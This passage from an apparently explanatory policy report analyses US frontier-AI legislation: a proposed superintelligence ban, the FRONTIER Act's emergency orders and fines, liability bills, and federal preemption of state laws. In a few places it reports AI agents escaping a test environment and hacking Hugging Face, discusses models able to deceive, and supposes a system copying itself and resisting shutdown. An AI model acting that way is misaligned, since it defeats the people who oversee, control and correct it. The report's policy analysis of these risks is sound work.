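Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. As evidence, it quotes the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list of abilities. The article also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research.

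The objection is right about the text. A defender could argue that no model yet automates the whole process of AI research, or that doubling the pace does not "greatly" accelerate it. Neither argument applies to hacking, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July. The deception trait is even broader, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request and there is no obvious minimum for what counts as the ability to "deceive".

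Sanders might accept that result for the most powerful models, since he wants companies to "hit the brakes". It is harder to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and with his hopes for medical breakthroughs. A hospital could lose a model it relies on because the model had some skill at hacking. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected some existing systems to be repaired. But engineers have no reliable way to remove deception from a model while preserving its other abilities.

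Minimum capability levels would solve much of this problem. For example, the bill could ban systems that can carry out most of a leading laboratory's research without human help, or that give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Someone would still have to design the tests, but companies would have a much better idea of what was illegal.

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which according to Reason uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A skinny bill would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from a programmer using an AI assistant to fix a training script.

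### The case for a ban

The sponsors argue that companies should not build something they may be unable to control. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments, which reflect how much risk each company is willing to take, "is not how this works in any other industry".

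Some employees of the companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and objected to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both have some inside knowledge of how the companies work, but such employees are a small, self-selected group, and others may disagree.

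A ban has one advantage over the FRONTIER Act, because an emergency order works only if the developer can still shut the model down. If a system became able to copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown, an order served the next day would be useless. Anyone who thinks this could happen suddenly has good reason to want a limit that applies before training. The precursor list is an attempt to set such a limit, since a model that can hack and deceive is closer to escaping control.

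Even some groups that worry about superintelligence thought the bill went too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed the AI Kill Switch Act, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Others, including people in the technology industry, object to forcing American companies to pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such agreements with the State Department's help, but American companies would have to stop immediately, while foreign rivals could continue until their governments signed one.

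Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 addresses the same danger by having the Energy Department help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would not authorise nationalization, in which the government takes ownership of a company or its technology. Congress would have to pass another law first. Nationalization also differs greatly from a ban, because the government might continue the work of a laboratory it took over.

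### What counts as imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* uses the same words and adds no time limit or probability. But a risk can be present when the harm is years away. A model that could help a terrorist make a virus creates some risk from the day it is finished, even if no terrorist has thought of using it yet. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could restrict any model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing a catastrophe.

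A court might instead require evidence that the disaster itself was close. That standard would work if AI agents had escaped and were attacking a power grid, but it would work poorly for misuse. The government seldom knows who is planning an attack, and by the time police found a terrorist growing a virus, the terrorist would already have received the model's help.

Federal mining law has a more useful definition. Inspectors can order people out of a mine where there is "imminent danger", meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it. If Congress adapted this for AI, the Secretary would compare how long a developer needed to fix a fault with how soon someone could exploit it. An easy jailbreak that produced virus instructions would qualify if the repair took a month, but not if the developer could install a working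 filter that afternoon.

The emergency finding also excludes a model's benefits, which an IVO must weigh. An IVO could approve a model because its benefits outweighed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic, and the Secretary could then suspend it over the same risk. A stricter test for emergencies is defensible, but the bill should explain how to reconcile the two decisions.

### Political misuse

The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss. A Secretary could use emergency orders to punish a company that had criticised the administration, or to hold back a model until a favoured competitor had launched its own. A Secretary could also refuse to act against a friend's company, since section 8 gives nobody the power to force the Secretary to act.

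Final orders have reasonable protections against this, since the Secretary must publish them, with redactions, and defend them in court. Provisional orders have far fewer. The Secretary need not publish them, and if one lapses without a final order, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. A company earning $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $2.5 billion in 45 days, and section 8 offers no compensation. Congress would receive the order within three days and could object publicly, but could cancel it only by passing a law. The simplest improvement would be to let a judge review a provisional order within a week or two. The judge could leave the order in force during the review, so safety would not suffer.

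Politics would still influence these decisions if Congress passed no emergency law. Politico reported that by July 2026 the White House had imposed abrupt restrictions on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. Foreign governments whose companies depend on American AI had become uneasy, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch".

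The FRONTIER Act is meant to replace such improvised action with a fixed procedure. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly referred to Section 8, and a developer could sue to block any action outside it.

The exclusivity clause is one of the bill's best provisions, but it would not apply if the White House described a model as an ordinary security concern and found another statute that let it act. An official with weak evidence could therefore face fewer obstacles by claiming a smaller danger. The clause does cover actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could question the official explanation, though a developer would need evidence of the government's real motive.

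## Fines, lawsuits and enforcement

A developer that ignored one of these safeguards would usually face a fine for each day it failed to comply. A few proposals also include prison sentences, mostly for people who defy a government order about a particular model.

| Proposal | Violation | Penalty | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Knowingly releasing a prohibited model | Up to 10 years in prison | Federal prosecutors |
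| S. 2938, September 2025 | Staying out of the testing programme, withholding materials, or releasing a model without complying | At least $1 million a day | Not specified |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Breaking the frontier model rules | Up to $1 million a day | US Attorney General, and sometimes state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Breaking a reporting, audit or verification duty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
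| FRONTIER Act | Operating without registration | $10,000 a day | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | Breaching an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | US Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act | Wilfully breaching an emergency order | A fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both | Federal prosecutors |

The SAFE AI Act would also include civil penalties, but Representative Sara Jacobs's office gave no amounts when it announced the outline.

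### Minimum and maximum fines

S. 2938 sets a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day". The bill sets no upper limit, gives judges no guidance on when to exceed the minimum, and doesn't specify who would collect the money. The Justice Department could probably sue under a general statute that covers civil fines when a law sets no procedure.

A high minimum fine is hardest on small companies. The two-person firm in the coverage section, which sells a customised version of a large model, would owe at least $365 million after a year. A court might refuse to impose that, because the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. The bill also has no start date. If the Energy Department took 90 days to open its programme, a company already selling a frontier model could, on a literal reading, owe $90 million before it had a programme to join.

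The FRONTIER Act sets maximums for its main fines, so a judge could fine a university spin-off $5,000 for a late report. But the bill text on Rep. Trahan's House website has no instruction to consider a company's size, intent or record, so two judges could set very different fines for the same breach.

The bill lists which breaches of its verification duties lead to a fine. The list omits a very large developer's duty to show federal officials the unredacted report from its IVO when they ask for it, and the duty to keep records for five years. It does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which places no duty on developers. The sponsors may have relettered the section and forgotten to update the list. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order a company to hand over the report.

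### Whether the fines would deter a large developer

Suppose Corvane, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, has annual revenue of $50 billion and goes a year without publishing a safety framework. The maximum fine for that one violation is

$1 million × 365 = $365 million

or about 0.7 per cent of its revenue. A company could treat that as a business expense. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which for Corvane would be $1.5 billion.

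Short violations cost much less. If Corvane breaks its framework by releasing a model 30 days before finishing the required tests, the maximum fine is $30 million, and an early launch could easily earn more than that. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, the expected fine is at most $7.5 million. The maximum fine for filing an incident report two days late is $2 million.

Fines for simultaneous violations add up. If Corvane has no framework and no auditor, has released three models without reports and has missed a quarterly summary of internal risks, it has arguably committed six violations. The maximum fine would then be $6 million a day, or $2.19 billion over a year, which is 4.4 per cent of revenue. The bill counts each day as a separate violation but doesn't otherwise specify how to count them, so a framework that omits five of the nine required topics could count as one violation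 or five.

Even when a court counts many violations, the fine may not be large. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million mailings as a separate violation of a consumer protection order. It upheld a total penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing.

The fine for breaching an emergency order is ten times higher, but it might still be too low. A model with $20 billion in annual revenue brings in about $55 million a day, while the maximum fine for continuing to run it is $10 million a day. If Corvane kept more than about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would make money by ignoring the order and paying the fine.

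The criminal penalty is much harder to treat as an expense, because it applies to anyone who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation. An executive who told engineers to keep the model running could go to prison. The criminal fine is a weaker deterrent than prison, at no more than $1 million per violation. Only the civil fine counts each day separately, so a month of defiance might count as a single crime. However, general sentencing law could raise the criminal fine to twice what the company gained.

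### Court orders

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could be more effective than any of these fines. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and the judge can then jail the people responsible and impose daily fines that rise until the company complies. The bill's limits don't apply to these daily fines.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General and participating states could seek injunctions to enforce the reporting and verification duties. Because a large developer would have to comply with its own framework, a judge could order it not to release a model that the framework forbids it to release. However, the Attorney General or a participating state would have to learn of the planned release in time, and an injunction could not retrieve weights that the company had already published.

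For most injunctions, the government would probably have to meet the usual tests, such as showing that waiting would cause irreparable harm. For emergency orders, if the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the federal court in Washington must issue an injunction even without proof of irreparable harm. The company can't defend itself in that case by arguing that a final emergency order was invalid, and would have to bring a separate lawsuit to make that argument.

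### Government lawsuits

Only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order. A state attorney general could sue to enforce the other duties after opting in to receive the relevant reports. The opt-ins for reporting and verification are separate, so a state that opted in only to incident reports could not sue a developer for refusing to hire an IVO.

Allowing state lawsuits is a useful precaution because the president can fire the US Attorney General, who might not want to sue a company the White House favours. But federal officials would keep considerable control. A state must normally notify them before it sues, and the Attorney General may join the case and appeal. If the Attorney General starts a separate case over the same violations, the state's case must pause.

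That pause could protect a favoured company. Suppose California seeks $300 million from Corvane, and the Attorney General files a competing case and settles it for $5 million. Corvane would argue that the settlement also ended California's claim. The bill expressly lets the state resume only if a court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits". This tactic would be harder if a judge had to hear from the state and find the settlement adequate before approving it.

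The June draft would also have allowed some state lawsuits, according to DLA Piper. Auditors could have referred violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have had to if a catastrophic risk was imminent. In the July bill, mandatory referrals go to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order but might be slower to punish the company.

None of these provisions would let a victim sue under the FRONTIER Act. A person injured by a developer's negligence would have to rely on other law, mostly state law.

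### Private lawsuits and Section 230

Blumenthal and Hawley's initial framework, as preserved by AGORA, proposed "private rights of action" that would let victims sue AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognised harms. The oversight body would also enforce the rules, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the same authority.

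The two senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. This provision of a 1996 law prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, so someone defamed on a social network can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection does not cover material that a company helps create, so it may never have covered chatbots, which write their own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in February 2023. A statute would spare victims from litigating the question.

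Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) in June 2023. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have removed Section 230 protection whenever the conduct behind a claim involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. This wording covered much more than chatbots. If a user wrote a libellous post with a website's built-in writing assistant, the website might have lost its protection even though the user supplied the lie. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, warned in *AI Bill Fails Unanimous Consent Vote in Senate* (2023) that the bill would create liability for autocorrect and photo-editing tools.

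The bill drew unusually broad opposition. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation alongside Americans for Prosperity among the groups that signed a letter against the bill, which they feared would threaten free expression and content moderation. On 13 December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed with the 118th Congress. A narrower version, limited to text or images that a company's own model generated, would have avoided the writing-assistant problem.

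### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley tried a different approach with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on 29 September 2025, the same day he introduced S. 2938. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would apply product liability, the law that covers faulty brakes and contaminated medicine, to AI systems of any size. A person harmed by one could win damages from its developer by proving any of the following:

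- the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing it;
- the developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

The last of these, strict liability, requires a developer to pay even if it took "all possible care". A victim claiming negligent design would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Harm includes physical injury, financial loss and emotional distress. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights.

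The bill would let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue. It does not list companies, although the section on developers' liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A manufacturer that lost $2 billion in an AI-assisted cyberattack might therefore have no claim under the Act. The Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, but the bill sets no amount.

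Victims would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and the period would not start for children until they turned 18. The Act would cover harm that occurred before it became law, which would help the families of teenagers whose deaths its sponsors blame on chatbots. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* calls this a possible due process problem, because companies would face new liability for products they had already sold.

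The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* tracking page still listed it as only "Introduced" in August 2026.

### Liability in place of listed safeguards

Supporters of liability argue that it makes companies take care without requiring Congress to know which precautions work. Sen. Durbin said that letting victims sue would force companies "to develop their products with safety in mind" (Sen. Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no statute mentions. Lawsuits can also make internal documents public, while incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would stay confidential.

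Safeguards listed in a bill can also give false comfort. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in September 2023 that audits, assessments and certifications were "half-measures" on their own, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He wanted lawmakers to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. Liability would not settle that question directly, but it could make the most dangerous products too expensive to sell.

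Critics expect liability to discourage useful products as well. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that S. 1993 "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". This seems exaggerated, because the industry has grown enormously since 2023 even though it is unclear whether Section 230 protects it. The concern is stronger for small developers, which could go bankrupt defending a case they would eventually win.

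The main weakness of liability for catastrophic risk is that no company can pay more than it has. In the pandemic example from the section on audits, halving the risk prevents $5 billion in expected harm. But a developer worth $500 billion would reduce its own expected losses by only $250 million (1/2,000 of $500 billion). If liability were its only concern, it would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on halving the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for nuclear power plants, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

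Victims might also struggle to prove which model helped a terrorist, particularly if he used several or ran one on his own computer. Liability is much better suited to harms that are common, traceable and small enough for a company to pay for, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself. To guard against an engineered pandemic, Congress would still need rules that apply before a model is released.

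The AI LEAD Act could make such rules more effective. Under the Act, a product that broke an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce, but a developer that complied could still lose. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, a victim could argue that Corvane's breach of its framework made its model defective. Corvane would reply that the FRONTIER Act regulates developers' conduct and sets no safety standard for models. Congress would therefore need to specify which breaches make a model defective.

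## Whether federal rules would replace state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models, and Congress would have to decide whether a federal law replaces them or adds to them. A federal ceiling displaces state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones. For example, no state can make food companies print a different nutrition label from the federal one. A federal floor, such as the federal minimum wage, sets a minimum that states may exceed. If a statute leaves the question open, judges have to infer what Congress intended.

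New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have given every company 15 days, because its sponsors chose to bar states from setting stricter rules. If they had made the federal rule a minimum instead, the two states could have kept their shorter deadline.

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of 2027. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois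 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the other details in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
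| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The published framework is the core of SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's original bill differed more from California's, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how the governor's amendments brought it closer. A developer can therefore base its paperwork in all three states on one framework and meet the ordinary reporting deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in these laws and in similar bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

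### Preemption without safeguards

Congress first tried to block state AI laws without creating many federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It exempted a few kinds of laws, including laws that apply generally and not just to AI.

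The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compared the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" because Congress wanted competition to set prices and schedules. The moratorium would have covered nearly everything a state might want to regulate about AI, whereas the 1978 Act did not ban state laws on aeroplanes in general.

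Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted with the majority once it was clear he would lose. He pledged to bring the idea back and included it in a legislative framework that September, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). A companion proposal would have let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles.

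In November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote against. President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). This attempt failed too, Tech Times reported.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order used other kinds of pressure. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. SB 53 still took effect as planned, three weeks after the order.

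Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the moratorium. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Representative Lori Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, had persuaded her to act. Their June draft offered federal safety rules in return for limits on the states.

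### The June draft's three-year ceiling

The draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives would have stopped states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included everything a developer does to a model before making it available, from setting training goals to deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced general laws, common-law claims and rules on what happens once a model is deployed. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

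The draft's limit on state laws applied to any AI model, while its safety duties applied only to frontier models. For example, a state could not have regulated how a company trained a small model to screen job applicants, even though the draft's safety rules would not have covered that model.

The timing also favoured developers. Preemption would have begun on enactment, but large developers would have had a year to retain their first licensed verifier. Because the verification section would have expired after three years, states would have lost three years of lawmaking for about two years of verification.

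According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the draft would have "federalized" the three frontier laws, a term the bill does not distinguish from preemption. It would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the draft would not override state laws such as Illinois's. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because under the draft's definition of development, a framework for deciding whether to release a model regulates development.

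Bullock expected the ceiling to block more state laws than its sponsors suggested. He thought courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In that case, federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

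A state law that requires chatbots to avoid certain conversations with children might refer only to companies offering chatbots. But if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat the law as regulating development. Bullock was therefore unsure whether the draft would displace Idaho's chatbot law. He was more confident that it would displace a Texas ban on developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material, because that ban is aimed at developers. General laws against such material would have survived.

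### Reactions to the draft

Labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours of its release on 4 June, according to Tech Times. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group within Trahan's own party, said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. Bullock thought this criticism was misguided, since no other federal proposal at the time had a more ambitious safety framework. But he opposed passing the draft as written because he thought preempting state laws would do more harm than the safety framework would do good.

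Some of the sharpest criticism came from groups that wanted federal safety rules. Brad Carson, president of ARI, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft fails that test for every model below the compute threshold.

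Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return". This ignores the audits and incident reports the draft would have required. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reported polls her group had published from the two sponsors' districts. In Obernolte's district, 56 per cent opposed his "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 63 per cent in Trahan's district felt the same way about their own state's laws. Few people favour weakening a safety law when asked in those terms, so the polls are weak evidence of whether voters would accept a ceiling on state laws in exchange for strong federal rules.

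The draft's safety duties were also a possible obstacle, because the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's proposal to copy the states

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law two days before the draft. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the common elements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then preempt state laws. Under the plan, CAISI would also evaluate models before release but would have no power to block them.

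Copying rules that already work is appealing because developers have begun writing the documents and Congress would not need to invent a format. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the plan, warned that preemption could take effect long before the federal system worked. Audits need standards and qualified assessors, and there is no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. If Congress preempted state laws first, companies might face neither state nor federal oversight for several years.

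That danger is greatest for duties that depend on new institutions. Congress could quickly replace California's framework requirement by adopting the same wording and requiring companies to comply immediately. Creating a competent federal testing body would take longer, though the states don't have one either.

OpenAI's proposal would preempt state laws dealing with "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan thought this would lead to years of litigation. For example, a state might require AI companies to stop their models from helping criminals break into bank accounts. A developer could argue that the law dealt with a frontier cyber risk and was therefore preempted, while the state argued that it was consumer protection.

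### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ceiling

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the summary from Representative Trahan's office, Section 9 would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how people deploy and use AI, and set rules for their own agencies.

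The Texas ban and Idaho's chatbot law would be much more likely to survive under this wording. California's requirement to publish training data summaries would probably survive too, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably also survive, because section 9 doesn't list that subject, and they would partly make up for the FRONTIER Act having none of its own.

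The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI said the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions "should inspire confidence" in Congress's approach. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, still presented the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork."

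By "new", the sponsors seem to mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, because the summary names the three existing state laws as the clause's targets. But the word could also mean only obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would leave those laws unaffected. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over the wording by listing the state provisions it wants to displace.

Trahan changed her approach in November, with revisions that would make the FRONTIER Act a federal minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also chose a federal minimum. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had planned a bill that would override state laws, but the scope of the override is unknown.

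### Illinois's audit under each proposal

Suppose Congress had passed each proposal in turn on 1 March 2027. Corvane, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, earns far more than $500 million a year, so Illinois counts it as a large developer and would require its first audit in 2028.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Illinois's audit of Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Ceiling on rules for AI development, for three years | Suspended until March 2030 |
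| FRONTIER Act, July | Ceiling on three kinds of catastrophic-risk duty | Probably displaced by the federal audit |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Override of unpublished scope | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's revisions | Floor | Continues |
| SAFE AI Act | Floor | Continues |

Under the June draft, Illinois would probably fail if it argued that auditing a released model concerns what happens after deployment, because the auditor would spend much of its time on how Corvane tested the model before release. Corvane would still face a federal review every six months, which is stricter than Illinois's yearly audit. The federal reviews would expire on 1 March 2030, and Illinois could probably resume enforcing its own law the same day. If its legislature had repealed that law in the meantime, Corvane would face neither a federal review nor an Illinois audit.

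Under the July bill, Corvane would have to retain a federal compliance auditor by 1 March 2028. The bill text linked from LegiScan closely follows the wording that Bullock quotes from Illinois's law. Both refer to generally accepted auditing practice and require "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Corvane would therefore exchange a state audit for a very similar federal one, with more detailed rules on the auditor's independence and access.

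If section 9 displaced Illinois's audit requirement for every AI developer, a smaller company could avoid auditing altogether. For example, a developer with annual revenue of $600 million might have trained one frontier model and spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require an audit because the developer's revenue is above $500 million, but the FRONTIER Act would not because the developer's spending is below $1 billion. The simplest remedy would be to displace a state duty only for companies that have the matching federal duty.

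Under a floor, Corvane would have to satisfy both laws. A single report from one auditor could probably cover both, since the requirements are so similar. But Illinois could later demand two audits a year or start choosing the auditors itself, and Corvane would have to comply. Under either ceiling, Illinois would need to persuade Congress to make such changes for the whole country.

### One national rule or several

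Supporters of a ceiling often cite cost first. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls regulatory fragmentation "a tax on experimentation", because money spent on lawyers in 50 states can't be spent on new products. This concern is serious for a start-up selling hiring software, which may face different discrimination and privacy rules in each state, but much less so for frontier developers, which are few and rich and face three similar laws. A narrow ceiling like section 9 would also leave most of the differing state rules in place, including those on hiring tools and chatbots.

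The better argument for replacing state laws is that one state should not set national policy. A company cannot train a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest state's training rules apply everywhere in practice. People in Ohio would live under rules made by California's legislature, which they cannot vote for. Frazier, testifying before a House Judiciary subcommittee, warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and cost Americans its benefits. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer urged Congress to adopt a national policy before states imported European-style regulation.

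This argument is a good reason for Congress to set national limits on how companies train models. It is a weaker reason to replace existing state laws, which mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans. A California rule requiring a developer to publish its safety framework would place very little burden on people in Ohio, who could also read the framework.

Federal agencies also have expertise that states lack. Bullock pointed out that Illinois's law gives no agency express power to write detailed auditing rules, which he thought would let auditors compete by being lenient. California has a similar problem with safety frameworks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework, and Bullock saw no realistic way for the state to demand more. The Commerce Department could write and enforce stricter rules. But a federal floor would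 bring in the same expertise while letting states go further, so this argument supports a federal law more than it supports a ceiling.

States can move faster than Congress, and the federal bills draw heavily on their work. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. Illinois then added an audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit resembles it. If Congress had imposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, it would have had no state laws to copy in 2026.

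Bullock worried most about losing the laws states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As models become more capable, voters may support measures that no legislature would have considered in 2026. A ceiling would block those measures in the areas it covers, and Congress might take years to update the federal rules. The risk is greater if federal officials enforce the law weakly. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. State attorneys general could enforce many of the FRONTIER Act's duties, but they could not strengthen regulations that the Commerce Department had made too weak.

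ARI would accept narrow preemption if the federal law were strong enough. It wanted preemption limited to functions Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It also wanted to prevent courts from inferring wider preemption, and to stop companies from using compliance with federal rules as a defense against lawsuits. These conditions are sensible, though people would disagree about whether a particular bill was strong enough.

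If section 9 took effect on enactment in March 2027, California's framework duty could end a year before the federal one began. Congress could remove this risk, one of the worst, by keeping each state duty in force until companies had to comply with its federal replacement. Audits would move to the federal system when federal auditors were at work, so a delay in Washington would not leave a gap.

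A federal floor could also avoid most duplicate paperwork if states accepted federal filings. SB 53 already allows this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule then also complies with California's.

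## Why no bill became law

Neither the House nor the Senate voted on any of the frontier model bills. A leading cause was the dispute over state laws, which largely determined who would support a bill. But several proposals stalled before that dispute could affect them, and most bills in Congress fail anyway.

### Where each proposal stopped

| Furthest point reached | Proposals |
|---|---|
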